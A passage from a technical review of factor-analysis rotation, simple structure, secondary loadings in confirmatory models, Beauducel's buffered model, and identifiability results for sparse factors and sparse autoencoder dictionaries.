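On the 26-variable version, by contrast, Browne ran several criteria, starting each from 100 random positions of the axes, and quartimax, varimax and direct quartimin each reached the same wrong answer every time. The most likely reason is that only three of the 26 variables are pure, meaning that they have a single large loading, compared with nine in the 20-variable version. Browne also attributes the failure to the complexity of the variables, and notes that artificial data without any non-linear formulas cause the same problem.

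Some less familiar criteria did better. One, geomin, is based on a formula that Thurstone published in 1935. It multiplies all the squared loadings in a row, whereas Carroll had multiplied them in pairs, so a single zero makes the product zero. This matches Thurstone's first rule and does not require independent clusters. Thurstone's algorithm for the formula did not work. The modern version adds a small constant to each squared loading and takes a root of the product. With correlated factors, Browne's 100 starts led to four different solutions, and 16 of the starts reached the right one.

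Of the methods that could find the right answer, only geomin with correlated factors gave it the best (lowest) criterion value. With the others, some wrong answer scored better, so an analyst could pick the right one only by knowing how Thurstone had made the data.

Browne also tried a weighting scheme that reduces the influence of variables that appear complex. Every criterion solved the box problem with this weighting. He then built a table of ten pure tests and two weak, complex ones. Ordinary varimax succeeds on this table, but it failed with the weighting, which discarded the ten pure tests and left the two complex ones to determine the axes. When most variables are complex, all the methods Browne tried required human judgement.

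Real test batteries seldom cause this much difficulty. On a classic set of 24 psychological tests, about two thirds of the variables are pure, and with uncorrelated factors almost all the criteria gave similar answers. But Browne reports a suggestion by the methodologist Allen Yates that researchers may select pure tests partly because the available methods work well only with those. If so, the many tidy varimax solutions in the journals are weaker evidence for independent clusters than they look, because researchers had already excluded tests that load on more than one factor.

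### Strictness as an adjustable setting

Rotation can produce exact zeros only if one of the equally well-fitting loading tables contains them, and with a limited sample, usually none does. Hirose and Yamamoto (2012), in *Sparse estimation via non-concave penalized likelihood in factor analysis model*, generated 50 observations from a model with independent clusters and then rotated the estimated loadings. Only one of the six loadings that should have been zero came out as 0.00. The others ranged from 0.07 to 0.12.

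The alternative is to give up some fit in return for zeros:

loss = misfit + ρ × penalty

The penalty is a measure of complexity such as Carroll's Q, and ρ sets its weight. Hirose and Yamamoto showed that ordinary rotation is the limiting case of this approach as ρ shrinks to zero. When ρ is tiny, minimizing misfit takes priority, and the penalty only affects the choice among tables of loadings that fit equally well.

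*Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) establishes the same link for a family of simple criteria. Each criterion sums |a|ᵖ over all loadings a, with 0 < p ≤ 1. With p = 1, raising a loading by 0.04 adds 0.04 to the total, whether the loading starts at 0 or 0.64. With p = 0.5, the same increase adds 0.2 if the loading starts at 0 but about 0.02 if it starts at 0.64. Smaller values of p therefore put more weight on making small loadings exactly zero.

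If a rotation produces independent clusters, it minimises all these criteria. The choice of p matters for tables with many zeros but some complex variables. In one example with seven variables, three of which load on both factors, the criterion recovers the true table with p = 0.5, but with p = 1 its minimum is a different table with fewer zeros. The paper still recommends starting with p = 1, because the calculation is easier and the results usually agree.

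A penalty on individual loadings can also give wrong estimates when secondary loadings are small but real. Hirose and Terada (2016), in *Simple structure estimation via prenet penalization*, drew 50 observations from a model in which every test has a main loading of 0.7 to 0.9 and a secondary loading of 0.2. They first penalised the sum of the absolute loadings. Even with a weak penalty, the secondary loadings of the first three tests were estimated at 0.00, 0.00 and 0.08, and those of the other three at 0.50, 0.38 and 0.40, about twice their true size. One axis had turned to pass almost straight through the first group, which brought that group's secondary loadings close to zero. This left the second group far from its own axis, which made its secondary loadings too large.

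Their alternative, the prenet penalty, is based on products of loadings. For a test with two factors it is

γ|a₁a₂| + ½(1 − γ)a₁²a₂²

With more factors, it sums this expression over all pairs. The first part produces exact zeros, and the second is Carroll's criterion up to a constant. The analyst sets γ between 0 and 1. The table below uses the same 50 observations and shows one test, whose true loadings are 0.2 and 0.9, as ρ increases with γ fixed at 0.01.

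| ρ | First loading | Second loading | Penalty | ρ × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.036 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 43 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.02 the penalty has little effect, and the result is close to a quartimin rotation. The six tests' secondary loadings range from 0.20 to 0.34, much closer to the true 0.2 than before. If ρ rose to 43 and the first row's loadings stayed the same, that test would add about 1.5 to the loss. Setting the first loading to zero removes that 1.5 but worsens the fit.

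Hirose and Terada prove that the prenet always produces independent clusters as ρ grows without bound. Every product of two loadings in a row must go to zero, so each test keeps at most one non-zero loading. The factor analysis then sorts tests into groups, and they show that it generalises k-means clustering, a standard method that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average. K-means corresponds to a table in which all the tests in a group have the same loading, whereas the prenet lets them differ.

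An analyst can therefore adjust how strictly to enforce simple structure, and can use the data to help decide, since each step towards independent clusters worsens the fit by a measurable amount. However, the secondary loadings in Hirose and Terada's example are all positive, so allowing the factors to correlate would have accounted for most of them. The example does not show how the methods would treat secondary loadings whose positive and negative values balance.

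### Objections to simple structure

Some critics doubted that factors are real. From 1916 onwards, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate without sharing any single ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because their selections overlap. If one test uses a share p of the bonds and another uses a share q, the expected correlation is √(pq). Shares of 0.64 and 0.49 give 0.56, the same correlation between vocabulary and reading that the factor model produced from loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, so an analyst cannot tell from the correlations alone which account is true.

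Thomson's account explains zeros less easily. If all tests draw at random from one pool of bonds, every pair should correlate positively. To explain why vocabulary and arithmetic are uncorrelated in the school example, we have to assume separate pools for verbal and numerical tests, which explain the correlations in much the same way as Thurstone's two factors. A pattern of zeros can therefore be good evidence that tests fall into groups, but it does not show that each group depends on one indivisible ability.

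A second complaint is that the criteria are arbitrary. Kiers records that Kaiser called Thurstone's rules "ambiguous, arbitrary, and mathematically unmanageable", but there is no psychological reason for the fourth powers in Kaiser's own criterion either. Kaiser offered one justification, a proof that when each test loads on only one factor, the varimax angle does not depend on how many tests each group contains. Kiers points out that the result does not extend beyond two factors. Simple structure also depends on the choice of tests, since a researcher can make almost any set of factors show it by assembling the right battery. Tucker (1954), in *The Objective Definition of Simple Structure in Linear Factor Analysis*, concluded that an objective definition depends on the design of the study as well as on the criterion.

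The choice of criterion sometimes makes little difference. Browne analysed 16 intelligence tests taken by 763 people, using geomin and an oblique relative of varimax. Both gave the same eight factors, with two tests loading on each. When he analysed 33 tests with data from at most 294 people, the two methods disagreed about some of the factors. Agreement between criteria is a useful check, but it is most likely to fail when tests are complex and samples are small, which is also when an analyst most needs it.

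A better reply comes from methods that reach the same answer without aiming for simplicity. Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005), in *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, rotated the components in the box problem to make them statistically independent, ignoring the loadings. This recovered the dimensions of each box accurately, and the loadings were also simple. Later work proved that varimax can recover the true factors under certain statistical assumptions. Simple loadings can therefore be a sign that the axes match the true factors, at least where those assumptions hold.

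The German psychologist Suitbert Ertel made the most sweeping attack on simple structure. Ertel (2013), in *Factor Analysis*, argues that it was a mistake from the start, because almost everything we can measure has several causes. Colour vision, for instance, combines signals from three kinds of receptor. Ertel quotes Harry Harman, the author of a standard textbook, who conceded that a solution with uncorrelated factors and one factor per variable is "practically impossible with empirical data". Ertel's method, Varimin, does the reverse of varimax and lets each variable load on many factors. To interpret a factor, Ertel looks for two variables with very different loadings on that factor and nearly equal loadings on all the others, and asks how the two differ in meaning.

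In Ertel's best example, researchers measured the systolic and diastolic blood pressure of 90 men six times within half an hour. Rotating to simple structure gives one systolic and one diastolic factor. Before rotation, the first factor is the general level of blood pressure and the second separates systolic from diastolic readings. Ertel finds the unrotated factors truer to physiology because systolic and diastolic pressure are two readings of one system. That seems fair, and it shows that a simple-structure solution can reflect how the measurements were taken rather than what caused them.

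Ertel's blood pressure example does not show that complex tables are generally better. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so his case rests on outside knowledge of physiology. In the box problem, outside knowledge favours simple structure. Thurstone made the data from height, length and width, and simple structure in his original sense recovers these even though most of the variables are complex, whereas the unrotated first factor measures overall size. If Varimin minimises what varimax maximises, as Ertel's description implies, it would also choose the 45-degree table for the six school tests, even if two separate abilities had produced the scores.

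Ertel also complains that simple structure makes general factors disappear, which matters for theories of general intelligence. Thurstone (1944), in *Second-Order Factors*, had already offered a way to recover them. If the factors correlate, an analyst can run a second factor analysis on their correlations, and a general factor may appear there. Ertel regards this as a cumbersome way to reconstruct something the unrotated solution already contained.

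Ertel's broader claim is that variables hardly ever depend on one factor alone. Analysts can test this by comparing how well models with and without secondary loadings fit the data, so it is not just a matter of how they rotate the factors.

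## Psychometric tests of strict clusters against secondary loadings

Psychologists usually test such claims with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA). The analyst decides beforehand which loadings are zero, unlike in the exploratory factor analysis described so far, then estimates the rest and checks whether the model reproduces the observed correlations. Analysts usually set every secondary loading to zero, which gives the independent clusters model.

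### Why strict clusters became the default

Setting the secondary loadings to zero removes the need for rotation, since any turn of the axes would make some of them non-zero. It also makes the pattern of loadings testable. The six school tests have fifteen correlations. Under independent clusters, the analyst estimates six main loadings and one correlation between the factors, which leaves 15 − 7 = 8 degrees of freedom, or ways the data could differ from the model. If every test may load on both factors, there are twelve loadings and one factor correlation, but two of those thirteen numbers only fix the directions of the axes. That leaves 15 − 11 = 4 degrees of freedom, which test whether two factors are enough but not the pattern of loadings.

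Zero is also the easiest value to defend for a secondary loading. A psychologist who writes a vocabulary test has reason to expect a high loading on verbal ability, but rarely has a theory that predicts a loading of 0.1 rather than −0.1 on numerical ability.

Marsh, Morin and colleagues (2014), in *Exploratory structural equation modeling*, report that CFA has largely replaced exploratory analysis in clinical research. They say that CFA models of questionnaires with several factors typically fail the usual standards of fit, partly because each item can load on only one factor.

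Those standards use a few indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which no variables correlate. It is 1 for a perfect fit, and many analysts want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and values below 0.05 count as good. The standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical difference between observed and predicted correlations.

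### Setting real secondary loadings to zero

Suppose that verbal and numerical ability are uncorrelated, and that each of the six tests has a main loading of 0.8 and a secondary loading of 0.15. A verbal test and a numerical test then correlate at 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.24. The strict model has no secondary loadings, so it can reproduce this correlation only if its factors are correlated. Two verbal tests correlate at 0.8² + 0.15² = 0.66, which the strict model fits with main loadings of 0.81. The estimated factor correlation is therefore 0.24 / 0.66 = 0.36, so two unrelated abilities appear moderately related. The analyst can't detect this error from the fit, because the strict model reproduces all fifteen correlations exactly.

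When secondary loadings have mixed signs, the strict cluster model fits poorly because correlations between factors can't account for them. It still estimates the factor correlation correctly, because the correlations between verbal and numerical tests average about zero.

Konold and Sanders (2023) confirmed both effects by simulation in *ESEM, CFA, and Somewhere In-Between*. In the conditions below, two uncorrelated factors each had three items with main loadings of 0.8. Four of the six items also had a secondary loading of 0.15 in absolute value. Each row shows averages over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people.

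| Signs of the secondary loadings | True factor correlation | Strict model's estimate | Strict model's RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0 | 0.27 | 0.090 |
| All negative | 0 | −0.26 | 0.089 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.00 | 0.162 |

The strict model fits worst in the only row where its estimate of the factor correlation is correct, so bad fit does not mean that the factor correlations are wrong. With weaker main loadings of 0.4 and all secondary loadings positive, the strict model estimated the factor correlation at 0.52 when the true value was 0, yet its RMSEA was 0.026, which most researchers would consider good. About half of the strict models in the simulation had an RMSEA below 0.05. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that fixing the secondary loadings at zero is harmless.

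Mixed signs gave less protection when the factors were correlated. With a true correlation of 0.5, the strict estimate was 0.61. This is probably because items with positive secondary loadings correlate more strongly with their own factor, so they have more influence on where the strict model places it and pull it towards the other factor. An item's correlation with its own factor is its main loading plus the factor correlation times its secondary loading, which gives 0.88 for an item with a secondary loading of 0.15 and 0.73 for one with −0.15.

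Questionnaire data show the same direction of change, though the true values are unknown. In *Development of a revised version of the transdiagnostic skills scale (T2S-R)*, the correlations between seven factors ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 under the strict model and from 0.24 to 0.59 when items could load on other factors. Only one secondary loading reached 0.3.

A researcher whose strict model fits badly usually looks for secondary loadings to add. The software lists how much the fit would improve if each loading fixed at zero were freed on its own. The researcher frees the most promising one, refits the model and repeats. In 1992 MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz examined this practice by drawing repeated samples from two large data sets. They found that the modifications could differ greatly from one sample to the next, and that the modified models performed erratically on new data. They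 recommended comparing several models specified in advance.

### Two ways to relax the zeros

In 2009 Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM). It lets every item load on every factor, as in exploratory analysis, but inside a larger model in which the factors can, for example, predict other variables. The analyst must still choose a rotation, such as target rotation, which turns the axes to bring the loadings that should be zero as close to zero as possible.

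Freeing the secondary loadings improves the fit but does not guarantee the right factor correlations. In Konold and Sanders's all-positive condition, ESEM with target rotation estimated the correlation at 0.24, hardly better than the strict model's 0.27. Rotating towards small secondary loadings moves the axes closer together whenever that makes the loadings smaller. *Small but nontrivial* compared six strategies for models in which each item also loads on a general factor. It also found that ESEM with target rotation performed unexpectedly poorly, although setting even small secondary loadings to zero was harmful too.

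The other relaxation is Bayesian. Muthén and Asparouhov (2011), in *Bayesian SEM*, point out that fixing a loading at zero implies complete certainty about its value. They replace the fixed zero with a prior distribution centred on zero, usually with a variance of 0.01, so that the analyst expects 95 per cent of secondary loadings to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The data can still move a loading away from zero, but the prior shrinks the estimate back towards it.

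They compared the methods on a classic set of 19 mental tests that Holzinger and Swineford had given to pupils at two schools. The tests were meant to measure spatial ability, verbal ability, speed and memory. For the Bayesian models they report a posterior predictive p-value, which is the share of data sets simulated from the model that fit it worse than the real data do. An excellent model has a value of about 0.5, and a value near zero indicates misfit.

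| Measure | Grant-White school (145 pupils) | Pasteur school (156 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| CFI, strict clusters | 0.930 | 0.882 |
| CFI, exploratory model | 0.991 | 0.972 |
| Posterior predictive p, strict clusters | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Posterior predictive p, small-variance priors | 0.361 | 0.162 |

Both relaxations fit much better than strict clusters, but they describe the tests differently. The exploratory model had six statistically significant secondary loadings at one school and nine at the other, with three in common. The Bayesian model had two at the first school and one at the second, with none in common. At the Grant-White school, the factor correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.39 in the exploratory model and from 0.44 to 0.56 in the Bayesian one. Muthén and Asparouhov expect strict CFA to give higher values still, because when secondary loadings are smaller, the correlations between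 factors have to account for more of the correlation between tests.

The choice of prior also affects the estimated size of the secondary loadings. In the Grant-White school data, the largest was 0.19 with a prior variance of 0.01, 0.28 with 0.03, and 0.33 with the widest prior tested. In a simulation with three secondary loadings of 0.3, all positive, and 500 people per sample, the method estimated one of these loadings at 0.21 on average and a factor correlation with a true value of 0.50 at 0.56.

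A prior centred on zero is a weak assumption of balance, since it treats positive and negative secondary loadings as equally likely. *A Comparison of CFA, ESEM, and BSEM in Test Structure Analysis* (Xiao, Liu and Hau, 2019) simulated data with secondary loadings and found that strict clusters did worst and Bayesian models with the correct prior did best. The mean of the prior affected the results more than its variance did, so the assumption of balance seems to matter more than the width.

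Fit indices reveal little about how much of an item's variation belongs to its main factor. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) compares a weak prior with one that drew on a language model, using the same questionnaire and leaving all secondary loadings free. The main loadings averaged 1.06 under the weak prior and 0.74 under the other, but the CFI was 0.988 for both.

### Beauducel's buffered simple structure

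Beauducel wanted a model that allows substantial secondary loadings but still makes a falsifiable prediction about them. He took the idea from R. B. Cattell and B. Tsujioka, who in 1964 described "buffered scales", sets of items whose loadings on an unwanted factor cancel out in the total score.

Cattell and Tsujioka were describing good scales. Beauducel turned their description into a constraint on a factor model. For each group of items and each factor other than the group's own,

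s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … + sₖnₖ = 0

where s is an item's main loading, n is its secondary loading on the other factor, and k is the number of items in the group. The main loadings serve as weights because items with high main loadings count for more in estimating the factor. Three factors require six such constraints, and five factors require twenty. Independent clusters satisfy all of them, since every n is zero.

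Shrinking the main loadings to zero would also satisfy the equation. Beauducel gives two ways to prevent this. The analyst can fit the strict model first and use its main loadings as fixed weights, then refit with updated weights until they stop changing. Or the analyst can replace each weight s with s² + 1, which is never zero.

His worked example has 18 items and three factors that correlate at 0.30.

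| Items | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 4–6 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 7–9 | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 10–12 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 13–15 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 16–18 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.60 |

For the first six items and factor 2, the sum is 3 × 0.60 × 0.15 − 3 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 0. Beauducel computed the exact correlations that this table implies and fitted three models to them, so there was no sampling error.

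| Model | Main loadings | Correlation of factors 1 and 2 | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.60 | 0.300 | |
| Strict clusters | 0.595 | 0.304 | 0.073 |
| Buffered | 0.600 | 0.304 | 0.002 |
| Strict clusters plus search | 0.593 to 0.773 | 0.624 | 0.059 |

The strict model's estimates are nearly perfect here. Each item has one positive and one negative secondary loading, so its correlation with its own factor stays at 0.60, and the distortion that Konold and Sanders found with correlated factors does not arise. But when Beauducel searched for the nine secondary loadings predicted to improve the model most and freed them, the factor correlation doubled and items with identical main loadings looked quite different. Sampling error can't explain this, so a search can give misleading results even with unlimited data.

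Beauducel argues that secondary loadings should balance because questionnaire items consist of language, and words have many small associations with other topics. If these associations scatter at random around the effect of the main factor, some will be positive and others negative. This argument supports only approximate balance. If six secondary loadings come from a distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, their average will typically differ from zero by about 0.06. The argument also depends on the mean being zero. If a school set all its numerical tests as word problems, every one would have a positive loading on verbal ability, and adding more such tests would not bring the average closer to zero.

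Beauducel interprets a factor by its whole item set, across which the effects of the other factors cancel. Other psychometricians distrust such averages. In *Why item parcels are (almost) never appropriate*, Marsh, Lüdtke and colleagues (2013) object to adding items together before the analysis, because this can hide a badly specified model. Beauducel keeps the items separate, so his tables still show the secondary loadings, but a reader who looks only at the total score would miss them.

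### The simulation

Beauducel then compared the strict and buffered models on samples from 20 artificial populations. Each population had three factors with six items each. The main loadings were 0.60 or 0.80, the secondary loadings were 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 in absolute value, and the factors were either uncorrelated or correlated at 0.30. He drew 1,000 samples of 150, 300 and 900 people from each population.

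The buffered model's mean RMSEA was below 0.05 in every condition, while the strict model's exceeded 0.05 whenever the secondary loadings were 0.10 or larger. The strict model's errors in the main loadings and factor correlations also grew with the size of the secondary loadings, while the buffered model's errors stayed nearly constant. When the true secondary loadings were zero, the two models were about equally accurate, except that the buffered model did slightly worse with 150 people, main loadings of 0.60 and correlated factors.

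Allowing balanced secondary loadings therefore does little harm when there are none. But every simulated population had either strict clusters or perfectly balanced secondary loadings, so the simulation doesn't test the buffered model when its assumption of balance is false. It included no secondary loadings with a common sign, which caused the worst errors in Konold and Sanders's study.

### The personality questionnaire

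Beauducel's real data came from 587 participants who completed the German version of the NEO-PI-R. This personality questionnaire has 30 scales, six for each of five factors: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

| Model | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict clusters | 395 | 0.627 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Buffered | 295 | 0.923 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
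| Strict clusters plus search | 346 | 0.917 | 0.058 | 0.037 |

The strict model fails by any standard. The search freed 49 of the 120 secondary loadings and reached about the same fit as the buffered model, which frees them all. Beauducel prefers the buffered model because each of the 30 scales loads most strongly there on the factor it was written to measure. After the search, two extraversion scales loaded more strongly on agreeableness than on extraversion.

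The buffered model's results are not evidence that the secondary loadings in this questionnaire balance, because the model has as many degrees of freedom as an unrestricted exploratory model with five factors. Thirty scales have 435 correlations. Both models have 150 loadings and ten factor correlations. The buffered model places 20 constraints on these numbers, and in the exploratory model 20 of them only fix the directions of the axes. Each model therefore has 140 free numbers and 295 degrees of freedom. The balance constraints remove only the freedom to rotate the axes. Beauducel says that his model is equivalent to a rotation when the factor correlations are free, as they were in this analysis. Consistent with this, the chi-square statistic stayed at 925.17 as he updated the weights.

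The reason is geometric. Each scale can be drawn as an arrow whose coordinates are its loadings. If one axis runs through the weighted average of each group of arrows, the secondary loadings measure how far each scale departs from its group's average, and these departures always sum to zero. An analyst can place the axes this way for practically any questionnaire, as long as they may meet at any angle. In the example with six tests whose secondary loadings were all 0.15, this procedure gives secondary loadings of zero and a factor correlation of 0.36. The result satisfies every balance constraint, although the loadings that generated the data were as unbalanced as possible.

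The rise in CFI from 0.627 to 0.923 still shows that, given five factors, many scales must have real secondary loadings, wherever the analyst draws the axes. If the scales in each group all pointed in one direction, the strict model would have fitted well, because it can also choose the angles between its axes. In the buffered solution, eight of the 120 secondary loadings exceed 0.30 in absolute value, and one neuroticism scale loads 0.45 on both neuroticism and extraversion.

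The constraint is perhaps most useful as a rotation method. Varimax and its relatives search for any simple pattern of loadings, whereas Beauducel's method aligns the axes with the groups the psychologist had in mind and leaves the secondary loadings visible.

### When balance is testable

Fixing the factor correlations, at zero or at other specified values, makes it possible to test whether the secondary loadings are balanced. In the personality data, this would add ten degrees of freedom, for a total of 305. The axes could then no longer move freely to the middle of each group, so unbalanced secondary loadings would worsen the fit.

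Beauducel recommends fixing the factor correlations at the strict model's estimates. This gave the test some power in his 18-item example, where misplacing a few items in the constraints raised the SRMR from 0.002 to 0.139. But the procedure is much better at detecting misplaced items than secondary loadings with a common sign, because the strict model's estimated correlations already include the effect of those loadings. In the six-test example, the strict model estimates the factor correlation at 0.36. Fixing the correlation at that value makes the buffered model fit perfectly, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the secondary loadings balance.

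Fixing the correlation at its true value of zero would reveal the imbalance, because no two perpendicular axes can run through the middle of both groups. The value therefore must come from outside the strict model, such as from a theory that the abilities are independent or an estimate from different tests of the same abilities. Psychologists seldom have either, but researchers who build artificial activations from known concepts can more easily test for balance in an SAE because they set the angles between the concept directions themselves.

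## Mathematical results on when sparsity fixes the features

Checking whether secondary loadings balance requires knowing where the axes lie. Correlations alone don't determine the axes, but strict simple structure can. Sparse scores can too, where each pupil, or each input to a neural network, has only a few active factors. Most of the theory that applies to SAEs relies on sparse scores.

### Why normal factors leave the axes free

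Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, worked out how far the factor model leaves the factors and loadings undetermined. If A is any invertible square matrix with one row and one column per factor, replacing the factors F by A⁻¹F and the loadings Λ by ΛA leaves every predicted score the same, because ΛA × A⁻¹F = ΛF. If the factors must be uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, A can only be a rotation, perhaps with some signs flipped. A rotation of m factors has m(m − 1)/2 free angles, which is one angle for two factors and 780 for forty.

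For many test batteries, nothing else is left undetermined. Anderson and Rubin proved this for any battery that, after any one test is removed, still contains two separate sets of m tests that each distinguish all m factors. The six school tests meet this condition. If vocabulary is removed, for example, reading and arithmetic form one such set, and spelling and algebra form the other.

Testing more pupils does not help identify the axes if the abilities and remainders follow normal distributions. Averages and correlations describe a normal distribution completely, and the rotated model predicts the same ones. If verbal and numerical ability are independent and normal, a plot of pupils on the two abilities is a round cloud that looks the same in every direction. It would look the same after a 45-degree turn, so without labels nobody could tell that it had been turned. To fix the axes, an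 analyst must either put conditions on the loadings, as Thurstone did, or find factors that are not normal.

### Heavy-tailed factors

In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that if independent variables have a joint distribution that looks the same after every rotation, they must all be normal. Independence makes the joint density of two variables a product, p(x)p(y), and rotational symmetry requires that density to depend only on x² + y². Only an exponential function turns sums into products, so p(x) must be proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²), which is the normal curve. In 1953 Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved the stronger result that any rotation that mixes two independent variables makes them dependent, unless both are normal. So if either factor is not normal, the two are independent only along the true axes.

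In a paper presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 2022, Rohe and Zeng used Maxwell's theorem to answer Anderson and Rubin. They showed that varimax finds the true axes when the factors are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that most values lie near the average and a few lie very far from it. A factor counts as heavy-tailed here if its kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal variable. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance.

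A short calculation shows why this works. Take two independent factors x₁ and x₂ with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and kurtosis κ. After a turn through the angle θ, the first new factor is y = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, and

average of y⁴ = κ − 2(κ − 3) cos²θ sin²θ

The other new factor has the same average. Varimax maximizes the sum of these averages minus a constant, so it selects the angle at which they are largest.

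| Kurtosis of the true factors | Average of y⁴ on the true axes | After a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

When the factors have a kurtosis of 9, varimax finds the true axes. When they are normal, it cannot distinguish the true axes from any other rotation. A uniform variable has a kurtosis of 1.8, and with two uniform factors varimax selects the rotation furthest from the true axes.

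Rohe and Zeng prove this for any number of factors. They assume that each row of scores is an independent draw from one distribution, that the factors are independent within a row, and that every factor is heavy-tailed. With unlimited data, varimax then recovers the true factors apart from order and sign. Varimax is applied to the scores here, so the loadings need not contain any zeros. If verbal and numerical ability were independent and heavy-tailed, then with enough tests and pupils this method would recover secondary loadings of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 as reliably as zeros.

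Sparsity matters because enough of it guarantees heavy tails. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3, provided its kurtosis exists. For a factor that is 1 on a share q of inputs and 0 on the rest, the kurtosis is 1/(q(1 − q)) − 3, which is 1 when q is one half, 4.2 when it is one sixth, and 98 when it is 1 per cent. In their interpretation, Thurstone was unknowingly checking for heavy tails when he looked for streaks in his plots. The theorem also allows factors to be active on the same input. For example, two independent factors that are each active on 10 per cent of inputs are both active on 1 per cent of them.

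The guarantee is weak when factors are close to normal. Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, simulated two independent factors without noise and measured the typical error in the recovered scores. The true scores had a standard deviation of 1.

| Kurtosis | Error with 100 rows | Error with 500 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

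At a kurtosis of 3.25, five times as much data barely helped.

SAE features pass the five-sixths test easily. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features, of which 40 are active on each input, so the average feature is zero 99 per cent of the time. But this is weaker evidence than it would be in factor analysis, where no rotation of a round cloud produces many zeros, so an analyst who finds them learns something about the data. A TopK SAE would produce the same share of zeros even from a round cloud, because its activation rule forces them.

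The rest of the theorem does not apply here either. Features of language are far from independent, since a text about jazz is also about music. Varimax only rotates perpendicular axes, so it can't recover a dictionary with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions.

### What strict simple structure adds

Under independent clusters, as in confirmatory factor analysis, the zero loadings fix the axes without information from the scores, even if the abilities are normally distributed and correlated.

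*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* extends the result to nonlinear relationships. Climate scientists measure air pressure at many points on a grid and want to find regions that vary together. In the paper's model, each grid point depends on one hidden regional variable, and the regions influence one another only with a delay. Any such model that fits the true distribution exactly recovers the hidden variables, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. A recovered variable may be a stretched version of one region's variable, but it never mixes two regions. The theorem holds even when the hidden variables are normally distributed, a case in which varimax on the scores cannot identify them.

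The method enforces a single parent by requiring a table of weights to have no negative entries and perpendicular columns. Two columns are perpendicular when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Since none of these products can be negative, each must be zero, so no row can have nonzero weights in both columns. This rules out balanced secondary loadings, which need both a second nonzero weight in the row and negative weights.

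Imposing strict structure can also improve accuracy when the data have that structure. Pensky simulated networks of 500 members, each belonging to exactly one of two groups. Plain varimax recovered the memberships with an error of 0.112, and keeping only the largest entry in each row reduced the error to 0.000. With sparser connections and less distinct groups, however, the same step raised the error slightly, from 0.414 to 0.434, presumably because the largest entry was often the wrong one.

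The paper on single-parent decoding describes its assumption, that each neuron depends on only one feature, as strong and unsuitable for some data, such as images. The assumption also cannot hold if every feature in a dictionary is to affect the layer and there are more features than neurons. In a layer of 768 neurons, for example, at most 768 features could have an effect. A theory of such dictionaries therefore has to rely on zeros in the activations.

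### Dictionaries larger than the space

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions, with nonnegative weights. There are M features in total, and at most K are active on any input. They call these features atomic and ask whether a different dictionary could describe the same vectors equally well.

Their theorem needs two more assumptions. One is that small groups of directions are distinguishable. If A is the table of directions, there must be a constant γ > 0 such that

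‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of weights v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The number is 2K because subtracting one K-feature description from another leaves at most 2K non-zero weights. If two different descriptions gave the same vector, their difference would be a non-zero v with Av = 0, which the inequality excludes.

The layer of two neurons and three concepts meets this condition if only one concept is active at a time, with γ = 0.71. It does not meet the condition for K = 2, because the three directions sum to zero. The condition is much easier to meet in larger spaces. For a fixed K, randomly chosen directions very probably meet it if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of features.

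The other assumption, richness, is that for every set of K features, the possible inputs combine them in enough different strengths that the combinations do not all fall into a few flat slices of lower dimension. This is demanding, because with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁶ such sets. However, the combinations can come from any input the model could receive, not only from the training data.

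Under these assumptions, any dictionary with the same M and K that also keeps small groups of directions distinguishable must match the original, except possibly in the order of its features. No such dictionary works with a smaller K, and one with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them on some input.

An example with two features, tiger and car, shows why. Suppose someone replaces them with their sum and their difference. A tiger on its own is now half the sum plus half the difference, so it takes two active features instead of one. In factor analysis this 45-degree rotation doesn't change how well the factors fit the data, but here it doubles the length of the description. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the example of a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree standing alone,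 which takes a second word to remove the sidewalk.

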